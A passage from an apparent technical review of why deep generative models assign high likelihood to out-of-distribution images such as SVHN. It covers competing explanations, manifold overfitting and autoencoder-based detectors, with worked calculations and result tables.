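Glow's structure suggests how this could happen. Each layer leaves half of its inputs unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scale for the other half. If neighbouring pixels predict a pixel well, the shift can subtract the prediction and leave a small remainder. Remainders near zero have a high density under the Gaussian at the end of the flow. House numbers are smoother than most photographs, so their pixels are easier to predict. If their remainders have half the standard deviation that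 the model learned from its training images, their average log density is higher by (1 − ¼)/2 = 0.375 nats (0.54 bits) per dimension, although the model has learned nothing about digits.

This explains the direction of the failure. A model trained on smooth images assigns high density to small remainders, so more detailed photographs, which leave larger remainders, get lower density. Simple images score high because their pixels are predictable. A similar explanation may apply to PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones.

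Changing the architecture is one way to test the explanation. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image, with fully connected layers. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved detection on the problematic pairs, although the model fitted the training distribution less well. A model can therefore fit held-out images better than another model and still be worse at detection.

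### Density where there should be none

Zhang and colleagues argue that estimation error causes the models to assign high densities to images of house numbers. Nobody would expect to draw such an image from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with unlimited samples, so they assume that the two distributions have disjoint supports.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the typical-set explanation wrongly assumes that images of house numbers lie inside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, in a region of high density and little mass. They object that no detector could then separate the two sets perfectly, even with exact knowledge of the training distribution. This is true, but it doesn't rule out the explanation, because a tiny overlap would cause only a tiny error rate.

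They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Take 100 independent coin flips, each with a 75% chance of heads. The typical set contains sequences with about 75 heads and leaves out the all-heads sequence, which is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore cannot justify treating the all-heads sequence as an anomaly.

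Zhang and colleagues use a small calculation to show how estimation error can make a model that generates good images rate unfamiliar images above ordinary ones. In their example, the true distribution is uniform over a million ordinary images, so each has a probability of 10⁻⁶. A model assigns 1% of the total probability evenly to 10,000 unfamiliar images and the remaining 99% evenly to the ordinary ones. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, while each ordinary one has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶.

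The model now ranks every unfamiliar image above every ordinary one, but 99% of its samples are still ordinary, and its average log likelihood on ordinary images has dropped by only 0.01. With 100 unfamiliar images instead of 10,000, the model needs to move only 0.01% of the probability to them, and the drop is 0.0001. Someone checking its samples and held-out score would not notice the problem.

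This can happen with real images if the unfamiliar ones occupy much less volume than the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues consider this plausible for smooth images, because far more combinations of pixels produce a textured picture than a smooth one. They admit that nobody can test whether the supports of the training and unfamiliar distributions are disjoint.

Some evidence suggests that the models could do better. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained a flow to assign low density to a particular set of OOD images. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and found that its scores on in-distribution images could stay high. So the same architecture can fit the training data about equally well with or without the failure, but ordinary training produces a model that has it. The remedy also requires examples of the OOD images, which Bishop's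 rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### High density on thin regions

Kamkari and colleagues explain geometrically how a region can have high density but contain almost no probability mass. Their simplest example is a mixture of two three-dimensional Gaussians whose centres are far apart. The first, with weight 1 − δ, represents the training data and is shaped like a sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The second, with weight δ, represents the OOD data and is shaped like a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two.

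Set σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001. The densities at the two centres are

sheet: (1 − δ) / ((2π)^(3/2) · σ² · ε) ≈ 634

thread: δ / ((2π)^(3/2) · σ · ε²) ≈ 6,349

The density at the centre of the thread is about ten times as high, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread. If δ and ε are both made a thousand times smaller, the density ratio is still about ten, but only one sample in a million comes from the thread. The thread is denser whenever ε is less than about σδ.

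The thread can be denser because it extends in fewer directions. Kamkari and colleagues call the number of directions in which the model's density extends around a point the point's local intrinsic dimension. It is two for the sheet and one for the thread. With equal mass, each missing direction multiplies the density by σ/ε. If that ratio is 100, a set of images with ten fewer directions than the training data can have a higher density even when its mass is smaller by a factor of almost 10²⁰.

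This gives a reason for the asymmetry. Pope and colleagues estimate a lower intrinsic dimension for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, and a still lower one for MNIST. A model can assign high density to simpler images while giving them almost no probability mass. To assign equally high density to more complex images, it would have to give them so much mass that it would start generating them.

To use this for detection, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local intrinsic dimension from the trained model itself:

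- **For a flow**, they run the map backwards, from latent point to image, and compute how far the image moves for a small step in each independent direction. They count the directions in which it moves by more than a threshold.
- **For a diffusion model**, they add slight noise to the image many times and record the direction in which the network would move each noisy copy to remove the noise. These directions point back towards the thin region, at right angles to it. The number of independent ones is the number of thin directions, which they subtract from the total.

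They choose the threshold so that the estimates for training images match those of a simpler method based on nearest neighbours. The detector then flags an image if either its density or its local intrinsic dimension is low.

| Training set, OOD set | Flow, density only | Flow, both thresholds | Diffusion, density only | Diffusion, both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
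| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The comparison somewhat favors the new method. A detector with two thresholds can reach the same false-alarm rate with many different pairs of thresholds, and the AUROC here uses the best pair for each OOD set, which nobody could pick without OOD examples. One option is to switch off the dimension threshold, so the method cannot score below density alone in such a test. This is probably why the last row does not change.

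The individual estimates are stronger evidence for the explanation. For a flow trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST digits had higher densities and lower local intrinsic dimensions than the clothing images, as the explanation predicts. But the estimates for diffusion models differ greatly from those of established estimators. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that the method still works because it depends only on how the estimates rank.

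### What adding noise reveals

The entropy account, which Kim and Yoon take from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022), starts from an exact identity. Let P be the training distribution, Q the OOD distribution and p the model's density. Then

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here H is entropy, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖p) measures how badly the model describes data from Q. Bishop's rule works on average if the left-hand side is positive. For a well-fitted model, KL(P‖p) is small, so the rule fails on average when the entropy of the training data exceeds that of the OOD data by more than KL(Q‖p).

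The low-contrast version of the 100-dimensional static has half the standard deviation, so its entropy is lower by 100 · log 2, or 69.3. KL(Q‖p) is 31.8. The average log density of the low-contrast patches is therefore 69.3 − 31.8 = 37.5 higher than that of the original static.

Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding noise, which always raises entropy, to the SVHN images and leaving the CIFAR-10 images unchanged. Noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, raised the AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 almost to 1. Noise of that size changes a pixel by two or three of its 256 brightness levels. The house numbers remain legible, but the model now gives the images low densities.

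This is good evidence that the densities depend far more on fine pixel detail than on the subject of the image. It does not distinguish the entropy explanation from the thin-region explanation, though, because noise also moves an image off a thin region. In the sheet-and-thread example, a step of 0.01 in a thin direction multiplies the density by e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰.

A detector cannot add noise only to OOD images, because it has not yet identified them. Kim and Yoon therefore use an encoder to set the amount of noise for each image. The encoder is ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They find the highest cosine similarity λ between the features of the test image and those of any training image. The noise has a standard deviation of (1 − λ)α, with α = 0.4, so a similarity of 0.95 gives 0.02 and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.08. The flow then computes the density of the noisy image.

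For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992. But the flow contributes very little, because the encoder detects the unfamiliar images and the flow mostly converts the amount of noise into a score. When Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image, the AUROC was 0.994. Using the similarity λ without the flow gave 0.995, and λ alone was at least as good as the full method on nine of the ten pairs.

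Kim and Yoon argue that the flow can add information when the similarity is less reliable, though they do not claim to beat λ. They tested this with artificial similarities that had an AUROC of about 0.76. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the combination reached 0.816, but the unmodified flow had already scored 0.997, so correcting it with an unreliable similarity made detection much worse.

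### Why tables rarely show the failure

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested whether the failure also occurs in tabular data. They trained NICE, a simple flow, on the normal rows of 47 tables and flagged rows with low density. The AUROC was below 0.6 on five tables and below 0.5 on only one of them (0.465). NICE's average AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best of 13 other methods.

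The paper counts a failure only if most of the other methods beat the flow and even the smallest winning margin is substantial. This is looser than requiring an AUROC below 0.5 in one respect, since a flow can score above 0.5 and still fail, but much stricter in another, since a single method that is barely ahead rules a failure out. On the table where the flow's AUROC was 0.465, seven of the 13 methods beat it, but one did so by just 0.0002, so the result doesn't count as a failure. The definition makes failures hard to find, but the conclusion does not depend on it, because no method beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table.

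Kim and colleagues say the difference from images arises because tables have fewer dimensions and their columns are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels.

Higher dimension makes an existing failure worse. If the training data are standard Gaussian and the OOD data have half the standard deviation, using low density as the OOD score gives an AUROC of 0.30 in one dimension, 0.20 in two and 0.02 in ten. Each dimension adds to the gap in average log density, and the gap grows faster than the random variation around it. But the AUROC is already below 0.5 in one dimension, so dimension does not determine the direction of the ranking.

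An experiment on images supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues reduced the images to roughly independent components and trained a flow with fully connected layers on those components.

| Training set, OOD set | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
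| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

Using fewer components weakened the failure but never removed it. Many tables have 30 columns or more, so low dimension cannot be the only thing that protects them from this failure. Local pixel patterns cannot fully explain the failure either, because this flow had no convolutional layers and did not receive pixels, yet it still ranked SVHN above its training data.

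The evidence on correlation is weaker. Kim and colleagues measure correlation by the ratio of intrinsic dimension to the number of columns or pixel values, which is at most 2% for the image sets and often above 40% for tables. Of the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below 50%. This figure would be more informative if compared with the share among the other 19 tables.

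The variance formula and the entropy identity suggest another reason, since both predict a failure only if the OOD data are more concentrated than the training data. Anomalies in tables are often rows with extreme values or odd combinations, so they are probably more scattered than the normal rows. If so, tables resemble the case of a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. This would also explain why plain density beat a typicality test on the tables, as it did for the Gaussian with evenly spread OOD inputs.

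### Which explanations can hold together

Most of the explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the same failure. Reliance on local pixel patterns can make a model assign high density to smooth images. If those images occupy only a small volume, the model can assign them high density without generating them. Smooth images also compress well and have low entropy, so the complexity and entropy accounts describe the same images in different terms. A model can fail in this way even if it fits the data well overall.

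The entropy identity is also compatible with estimation error. If the supports are disjoint and the model is exact, KL(Q‖p) is infinite and no entropy gap can outweigh it. With disjoint supports, the failure can therefore occur only if the model wrongly assigns positive density to the OOD images, which makes the divergence finite.

Kamkari and colleagues nevertheless reject poor fit as the explanation. They point out that their models also rate OOD images above images the models generated, and a model is by definition an exact density for its own samples. But the model in Zhang and colleagues' calculation with a million images would do the same, since it gives each unfamiliar image a higher probability than the ordinary images that make up 99% of its samples. Both groups agree that the supports are probably disjoint and that the error occupies a region with very little probability mass. They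 disagree mainly about whether to call such a model a poor fit.

The estimation-error and typical-set explanations conflict over whether house numbers truly have a high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution. If they do, even a perfect model would fail, so the detection rule has to change. If their true density is zero, the rule is sound for such images and the models have to change. Experiments on trained models cannot easily settle this, because both explanations predict that the models will assign high densities to house numbers but not produce them as samples.

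Even if the supports are disjoint, a better fit to the training data would not necessarily solve the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' calculation, correcting the error for 100 unfamiliar images improves the average log likelihood by 0.0001. With 50,000 training images, random variation in the score would easily hide a gain that small. Ordinary training therefore barely constrains the density in regions containing such images, so the density there depends largely on the model's architecture.

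## Compressing with an autoencoder before estimating density

If photographs lie near a thin surface in pixel space, a density model can raise its likelihood simply by concentrating more tightly around that surface. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, show that such a model can concentrate on the surface yet assign the wrong probabilities to different parts of it. They propose compressing the inputs with an autoencoder first, then fitting the density to the codes.

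### Unlimited likelihood with the wrong weights

Their simplest example has data at only two points on a line: −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model is a mixture of two Gaussian bumps of width σ. Suppose that the bumps already sit on the two points and that the bump at −1 has weight λ. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a density model, looks for the parameters that give the training data the highest average log density. For narrow bumps, that average is

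0.3 · log λ + 0.7 · log(1 − λ) − log σ − 0.92

The first two terms are largest at the correct weight, λ = 0.3, where they add up to −0.61. At λ = 0.8 they add up to −1.19, so the wrong weights lower the average log density by 0.58 if the width stays the same. But −log σ grows without limit as the bumps get narrower. The average log density is 3.08 with the correct weights and a width of 0.01, but rises to 4.80 with the wrong weights and a width of 0.001.

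At equal widths, the correct weights still give the highest likelihood, so an optimiser that always chose the best weights would find them, but a trained neural network can miss them. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained a small VAE on 1,000 samples, 693 of which had the value 1. Even after they rounded each output to −1 or 1, the model gave the value 1 a probability of only 0.53.

### The manifold overfitting theorem

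The theorem extends this example to surfaces. Let M be a smooth m-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space, with m < d, and let P† be *any* distribution with a continuous, positive density along M. Then there is a sequence of models with densities p₁, p₂, … on the full space such that, as t grows,

- the models converge to P†,
- pₜ(x) → ∞ at every point x on M, and
- pₜ(x) → 0 at every point x outside M and its edges.

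The likelihood can grow without limit while the model approaches P†, which does not have to be the distribution of the data.

The proof blurs P† with Gaussian noise of width σ and lets σ shrink to zero. The mass of P† within σ of a point on M is proportional to σᵐ, and the height of a Gaussian bump in the full space is proportional to σ⁻ᵈ. The blurred density at that point is therefore at least of order σ^(m−d), which goes to infinity because m is smaller than d.

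If CIFAR-10 images have 26 intrinsic dimensions, the exponent m − d is 26 − 3,072 = −3,046, so halving the width multiplies the density by about 10⁹¹⁷. Making the model 0.02% narrower can offset an error that lowers average log density by 0.58, like the wrong weights in the two-point example. A small error in how a model fits the thickness of the surface can therefore outweigh the signal about how the data are distributed along it.

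Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, diminishes with more data and shows up as a low likelihood on held-out examples. Manifold overfitting can persist even with unlimited data. Comparing training and test likelihoods does not reveal it, because held-out examples lie on the same surface as the training examples and also get very high densities.

Here, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the model is infinite for every model with a density on the full space, whatever its likelihood. Maximising likelihood is therefore not equivalent to minimising this divergence, the equivalence textbooks often use to justify maximum likelihood. Training may not even settle on a single wrong distribution, since a sequence of models can alternate between two wrong distributions while its likelihood keeps growing.

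The theorem shows that all this can happen, but not how often. In one test, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a circle in the plane, most of them on the right-hand side. They fitted an energy-based model, a network that assigns each point an energy, with lower energies meaning higher densities. The model learned the circle's shape but put the highest density at the top. An autoencoder with a one-number code, followed by an energy-based model of the codes, correctly put the highest density on the right. Results varied between training runs, and the paper shows the best run of each method.

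The third part of the theorem is favorable for OOD detection, since a model that concentrates on the right surface gives every input away from it a density close to zero. But the model can misrank inputs on the surface, so a detector could flag common inputs and pass rare ones. Manifold overfitting alone therefore does not explain why models assign higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, unless the house numbers lie on or very near the surface the model has learned.

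### Adding noise to the data

Adding a little Gaussian noise to every training image gives the data a proper density, because they no longer lie on a surface without volume. But by the argument in the proof, this density is extremely peaked when the noise is small, and it may be hard to learn.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues tested this by training models with and without noise, using the best of five noise levels. They judged the results by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated images with those of real ones; lower values are better. They could not use likelihood, because manifold overfitting raises it. The table also includes a normalising flow from a follow-up paper, *Denoising Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022).

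| Model | Noise | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | no | 184.0 | 179.1 | 300.1 | 257.8 |
| VAE | yes | 185.9 | 183.4 | 302.2 | 257.8 |
| Energy-based | no | 84.2 | 135.6 | 228.4 | 201.4 |
| Energy-based | yes | 101.0 | 135.3 | 235.0 | 200.6 |
| Autoregressive | no | 98.7 | 72.7 | 168.3 | 162.6 |
| Autoregressive | yes | 34.7 | 23.1 | 149.2 | 136.1 |
| Flow | no | 137.2 | 110.5 | 231.9 | 222.7 |
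| Flow | yes | 103.2 | 72.3 | 222.0 | 222.9 |

Noise helped the autoregressive model on all four datasets and the flow mainly on the two greyscale ones. It did not help the VAE or the energy-based model.

A model trained on noisy images learns to generate noisy images, so the follow-up also tested two ways to remove the noise. The first shifts each generated image x to x + σ² ∇ log p(x), a small step towards higher density. The result is the best estimate of the clean image if p is the true density of the noisy images. The second gives the model the noise level during training and sets it to zero when generating. The first method made almost no difference. The second improved the flow's FID on MNIST from 103.2 to 87.4, but did not improve it on FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that the noisy density may still have been too peaked to learn.

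It also notes that autoregressive models that predict whole-number pixel values cannot suffer from manifold overfitting, because a probability, unlike a density, cannot exceed one. PixelCNN is usually a model of this kind, but it also assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so at least that failure must have another cause.

### Encoding first, then fitting a density

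The two-step method removes the mismatch in dimension instead of covering it with noise:

1. Train an encoder f, whose codes have m numbers, together with a decoder g. An ordinary autoencoder does this by minimising the average of ‖x − g(f(x))‖² over the training data.
2. Freeze both networks and encode every training input as z = f(x).
3. Fit a density p_Z to the codes by maximum likelihood, with a flow, a VAE or any other density model.
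4. To generate an input, draw a code from p_Z and decode it. To get the density of an input x on the surface, compute

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) / √det(JᵀJ)

Here J is the matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives at f(x), with one row for each pixel value and one column for each coordinate of the code. The square root is the decoder's volume factor, which is how much it stretches a small volume of codes when mapping it onto the surface.

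Suppose the data lie evenly along the upper half of a circle of radius 3. The code is the angle z, between 0 and π, and the decoder is g(z) = (3 cos z, 3 sin z). The codes have a density of 1/π, or 0.318. The decoder moves 3 units along the arc per unit of angle, so JᵀJ = 9 and the density on the arc is 0.318/3 = 0.106. The arc is 3π ≈ 9.42 units long, so the density integrates to 9.42 × 0.106 ≈ 1. This density is per unit of length along the arc, not per unit of area.

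Other models already had this structure. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues mention earlier pairs of VAEs trained one after the other, and latent diffusion, which fits a diffusion model to a VAE's codes. Järve and colleagues used latent diffusion models for OOD detection in 2025.

### When the two steps recover the distribution

The correctness theorem assumes that the data distribution P* lies on an m-dimensional surface M and that the decoder g undoes the encoder f, so g(f(x)) = x with probability one for x drawn from P*. Under these assumptions, encoding the data and decoding the codes gives back exactly P*, so a perfect model of the codes yields a perfect model of the data.

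Two further conditions justify maximum likelihood in the second step. P* must have a continuous, positive density along M, and f and g must have continuous derivatives. The codes then have an ordinary density in m dimensions, so a model can no longer increase the likelihood without limit by concentrating on a lower-dimensional set. The encoder and decoder are exact inverses between M and the set of codes, which makes the formula in step 4 valid.

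These conditions are hard to meet. No trained autoencoder reconstructs every image perfectly, and sometimes the shape of the surface makes perfect reconstruction impossible. Photographs of a cup through a full turn of the turntable form a closed loop. A continuous encoder that outputs one number must give at least two different photographs the same code, just as a rubber band cannot lie flat along a line without folding. Two numbers are enough to represent the loop as a circle, but the codes then lie on a curve in a plane, and manifold overfitting can occur again in the latent space.

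The user has to choose the length of the code without knowing m. If the code is too short, the decoder cannot reproduce the surface, and if it is too long, the codes lie on a lower-dimensional set within the code space. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used codes of 20 numbers for all their image sets, close to the estimates of Pope and colleagues, and did not tune this choice. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it does not establish how many images the second step needs.

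The experiments suggest that training the two networks separately matters a great deal. A VAE with a flow fitted to its codes afterwards had an FID of 52.9 on SVHN and 175.1 on CIFAR-10. Training the same two networks together by maximum likelihood gave 252.6 and 261.8. As expected, the two-step method did not help on a two-dimensional Gaussian, which has no thin surface. A second VAE brought no improvement with two-number codes, and the method failed completely with one-number codes.

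The comparison between the two-step method and adding noise is less clear. The autoregressive model trained on noisy images had a lower FID than its two-step counterpart on three of the four datasets, for example 23.1 against 76.0 on FashionMNIST. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call these scores unreliable because the two-step samples looked better to them. They may be right, but elsewhere FID is their main evidence for the two-step method.

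### OOD detection with the two-step method

For OOD detection, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used two types of encoder-decoder model that do not provide densities themselves. A BiGAN adds an encoder to a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator against a network that learns to distinguish generated samples from real ones. A Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE) is an autoencoder with a penalty that pushes its codes towards a Gaussian distribution. The baselines were larger density models trained directly on pixels.

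The table shows the percentage of images that a density threshold classified correctly, with both datasets weighted equally. Densities above the threshold always counted as in-distribution, so values below 50% mean that the OOD images tended to have higher densities.

| Density model | FashionMNIST, MNIST: pixels | BiGAN codes | WAE codes | CIFAR-10, SVHN: pixels | BiGAN codes | WAE codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
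| Autoregressive | 9.9 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 15.5 | 38.0 | 40.1 |
| Energy-based | 32.5 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| Flow | 36.4 | 84.2 | 95.4 | 18.6 | 40.1 | 46.1 |
| VAE | 96.1 | 59.7 | 92.5 | 23.8 | 38.1 | 41.4 |

With compression, the flow succeeded on MNIST, where it had failed on pixels. The VAE had already worked there, and compression made it worse. On SVHN, every two-step model beat its pixel-based counterpart, but none reached 50% accuracy. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues fairly present this as progress on an unsolved problem, but a detector with 49.3% accuracy is of no practical use.

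These scores also do not test the theorem directly, because the table uses only the density of the code, p_Z, while the theorem gives a density on the surface, which includes the volume factor. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues expected p_Z alone to be more reliable because real autoencoders do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. But p_Z, like any density, depends on the coordinates, so an equally good encoder could produce a different ranking.

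A linear encoder shows why compression may not help with house numbers. If we halve an image's contrast around the average training image, its code moves halfway towards the average code. If the training codes are Gaussian with 20 coordinates, the average log density of the low-contrast codes is 20 × (1 − ¼)/2 = 7.5 higher than that of the training codes. This gap is much smaller than the 1,152 that the same calculation gives in pixel space, but the low-contrast images still wrongly score higher than the training images. Real encoders are not linear, but Kim and colleagues' results with 30 image components followed the same pattern.

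### What regularisation does to the codes

Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct its inputs does not encourage it to arrange its codes in a way that makes their density easy to estimate. If the encoder multiplies every code by 1,000 and the decoder divides by 1,000 first, the reconstructions stay the same. The codes can also form separate clusters, and the training loss does not constrain what the decoder outputs in the gaps between them. A density model then has to fit a more complicated distribution than necessary.

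A VAE controls this by encoding each input as a small Gaussian cloud instead of a single point. Its training loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the cloud and a standard Gaussian. For a cloud with mean μ and standard deviation s in one coordinate, the penalty is

½ (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

A cloud with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation s = 1 has no penalty, but it is the same for every input, so it carries no information. With s = 0.1, the penalty is 2.3 for μ = 1, 6.3 for μ = 3 and about 5,000 for μ = 100. The μ² term therefore prevents the means from growing without limit. The log term prevents the clouds from shrinking to points, and the decoder must rebuild the input from any point in its cloud. As a result, nearby codes decode to similar images, and neighbouring clouds tend to fill the gaps between codes.

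The penalty competes with reconstruction, and *Probabilistic Auto-Encoder* (Böhm and Seljak, 2020) describes problems at both extremes. If the penalty is too weak, the codes do not match the standard Gaussian, so codes drawn from that Gaussian can land where the decoder has never been trained. If it is too strong, some coordinates stop carrying information and the reconstructions get worse.

Fitting a density after training the autoencoder avoids part of this conflict, because the codes no longer have to follow a distribution chosen in advance. Böhm and Seljak trained an ordinary autoencoder with 32-dimensional codes on FashionMNIST, then fitted a flow to the codes. Samples from this model had an FID of 35.4, compared with 56.3 for a VAE with a tuned penalty and 102.4 for one with an untuned penalty. Its mean reconstruction error was 0.077, compared with 0.114 for the tuned VAE and 0.084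 for the untuned one.

The regularised autoencoders of Ghosh and colleagues (2020) keep some of the structure of a VAE's latent space without randomly sampling the codes. According to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, the method trains an autoencoder with added regularisers and then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the codes. The aims are a smooth decoder, few gaps between codes and a stable scale.

Such a method needs to limit both the size of the codes and the steepness of the decoder. If it penalises only large codes, the encoder can shrink them all while the decoder becomes steeper to compensate, and if it penalises only steepness, the codes can spread out. Multiplying all the codes by c, with the decoder compensating, changes a penalty on squared code length from a to a · c² and a penalty on the decoder's squared slope from b to b/c². Their sum is smallest at c = (b/a)^(1/4), so the two penalties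 together fix the scale. Limiting the slope also prevents a small change in the code from producing a large change in the image.

Regularisation makes the density of the training codes easier to estimate, but it does little to constrain where the encoder puts inputs that were not in the training data. A penalty that draws codes together may even place those inputs closer to the training codes.

### How the length of the code moves the signal

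Böhm and Seljak's probabilistic autoencoder also serves as an OOD detector. They approximate the log density of an image x, with reconstruction x̂ and code z, by

−½ · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / sᵢ² + log p_Z(z)

where sᵢ is the typical reconstruction error of pixel i on held-out data. The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the image, and the second how unusual its code is. The derivation also produces a term that plays the part of the decoder's volume factor, but they left it out because it was numerically unstable.

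The argument for compression rests on a linear version of manifold overfitting. In a Gaussian model, a direction in which the data have variance v adds −½ [1 + log(2πv)] to the average log density. This term is −1.4 for a variance of 1 and 5.5 for a variance of 0.000001, so corner pixels that are nearly always black can dominate the likelihood, although they carry little information about what an image shows. Compressing images to a short code leaves out such low-variance directions before the density is estimated.

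The length of the code determines which of the two terms, reconstruction error or code density, detects an unfamiliar image. Böhm and Seljak trained autoencoders on FashionMNIST and tested them on MNIST digits. With four-number codes, the decoder could produce only images that looked like clothing, so the digits had large reconstruction errors. With 32 numbers, it reconstructed the digits well, so the error was little help in detecting them. But the code then had to contain whatever made a digit unlike clothing, which made its density a good signal. Density became the better signal at a code length of about 16.

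The table gives the AUROC for each term on its own. Omniglot is a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The flipped images are FashionMNIST test images, mirrored or upside down.

| Score | MNIST | Omniglot | Flipped left to right | Flipped upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, 4-number code | 0.986 | 0.916 | 0.689 | 0.880 |
| Density of the code, 64-number code | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.698 | 0.891 |

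The low values for mirror images are unsurprising because many shirts and dresses are nearly symmetric. All these models were trained on FashionMNIST, so the results do not show whether the method would work for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

The best code length for detection may differ from the one the correctness theorem requires. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used 20 numbers to match the intrinsic dimension of the images, and by their argument a 64-number code for FashionMNIST allows manifold overfitting. But the extra numbers can record features that vary little among clothes and a lot between clothes and digits, which a code just long enough for the training data may omit.

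### Kernel densities on the codes

If the codes are short enough, the kernel estimate becomes practical again. In *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) use one to find out why a classifier is uncertain about an input. Their encoder is the classifier's own feature extractor rather than an autoencoder, and they found that about ten features were enough. They standardise the features, use Gaussian kernels of width 1, and flag a test input if its density is lower than that of every training input.

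The latent space was chosen for density estimation because inputs with similar features are guaranteed to get similar predictions. The classifier computes its class probabilities from the features by a linear map and a smooth normalisation, so the difference between two predictions is at most a constant times the distance between the features. Pixel space has no such guarantee, and a tiny change there can reverse a prediction. However, an unfamiliar image whose features fall among those of the training data can still get a wrong prediction.

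The estimate is rough. For ten-dimensional Gaussian data, bumps of width 1 would reduce the average estimate at the centre to 1/32 of the true density. Sun and colleagues reply that the density only has to measure closeness to the training data. The threshold is a bigger concern because it depends on the most isolated training input. If that input has no neighbours, its density comes only from its own bump, and a test input can match that density if about 90 training inputs lie at a distance of 3 from it.

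On a test set of handwritten digits with 1,000 FashionMNIST images mixed in, the kernel method found every OOD image without a false alarm. An autoencoder-based detector did the same, and isolation forest, a standard method, came within 0.02% of it, so this test was too easy to show which method is best. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and MNIST digits as the OOD images, the kernel method found 95.9% of the digits, and 98.6% of the images it flagged were digits. This test was also easy, because grey digits on a black background look very different from colour photographs.

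In *Latent Anomaly Detection Through Density Matrices*, Gallego-Mejia, Bustos-Brinez and González (2024) train the autoencoder and an approximate kernel density together. They append two numbers to each code, one for how far the reconstruction is from the input and one for how well the two align, so the density covers reconstruction quality as well as the code. Their approximation summarises the training codes in a fixed-size matrix instead of storing every code.

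Joint training can lead the encoder to erase differences between inputs, a risk that the two-step method avoids. With a fixed bandwidth, the density of the training codes is highest when all the codes coincide, so maximizing the likelihood term pushes them together. Only the reconstruction term counteracts this, and the user has to set the balance between the two terms. In the experiments, the version with an autoencoder did better than the version without one on high-dimensional datasets, but worse on datasets with fewer dimensions. These results are consistent with compression helping mainly where direct estimation is difficult.

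### Inputs off the surface

The correctness theorem requires the decoder to undo the encoder only for inputs on the surface. An OOD detector also receives inputs off the surface, and the encoder maps these to codes too.

For data on the half circle of radius 3, the encoder maps each point to its angle. The point (0, 3) lies on the arc and has an angle of 90°. The point (0, 10) is far from all the data but has the same angle, so it gets the same code and the same density, 0.106.

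An encoder that turns 3,072 pixel values into 20 numbers allows far more such coincidences. The images that share a given code typically form a set with 3,052 dimensions, and only one of those images lies on the surface if the encoder works as intended. Training on familiar images does nothing to ensure that unfamiliar ones land where the codes are sparse. In the example, the decoder would rebuild (0, 10) as (0, 3), an error of 7 units that the density of the code cannot reflect.

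## Scoring inputs by how well an autoencoder reconstructs them

The simplest detector based on an autoencoder uses only the reconstruction error and fits no density at all. It computes

s(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

where f is the encoder and g the decoder, and flags an input if the score exceeds a threshold.

This method relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are harder to reconstruct. A short code has limited capacity, and training uses it to encode whatever distinguishes the training inputs from one another. But the training loss has no term for unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't stop the network from reconstructing some of them well.

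### Two outliers near a line

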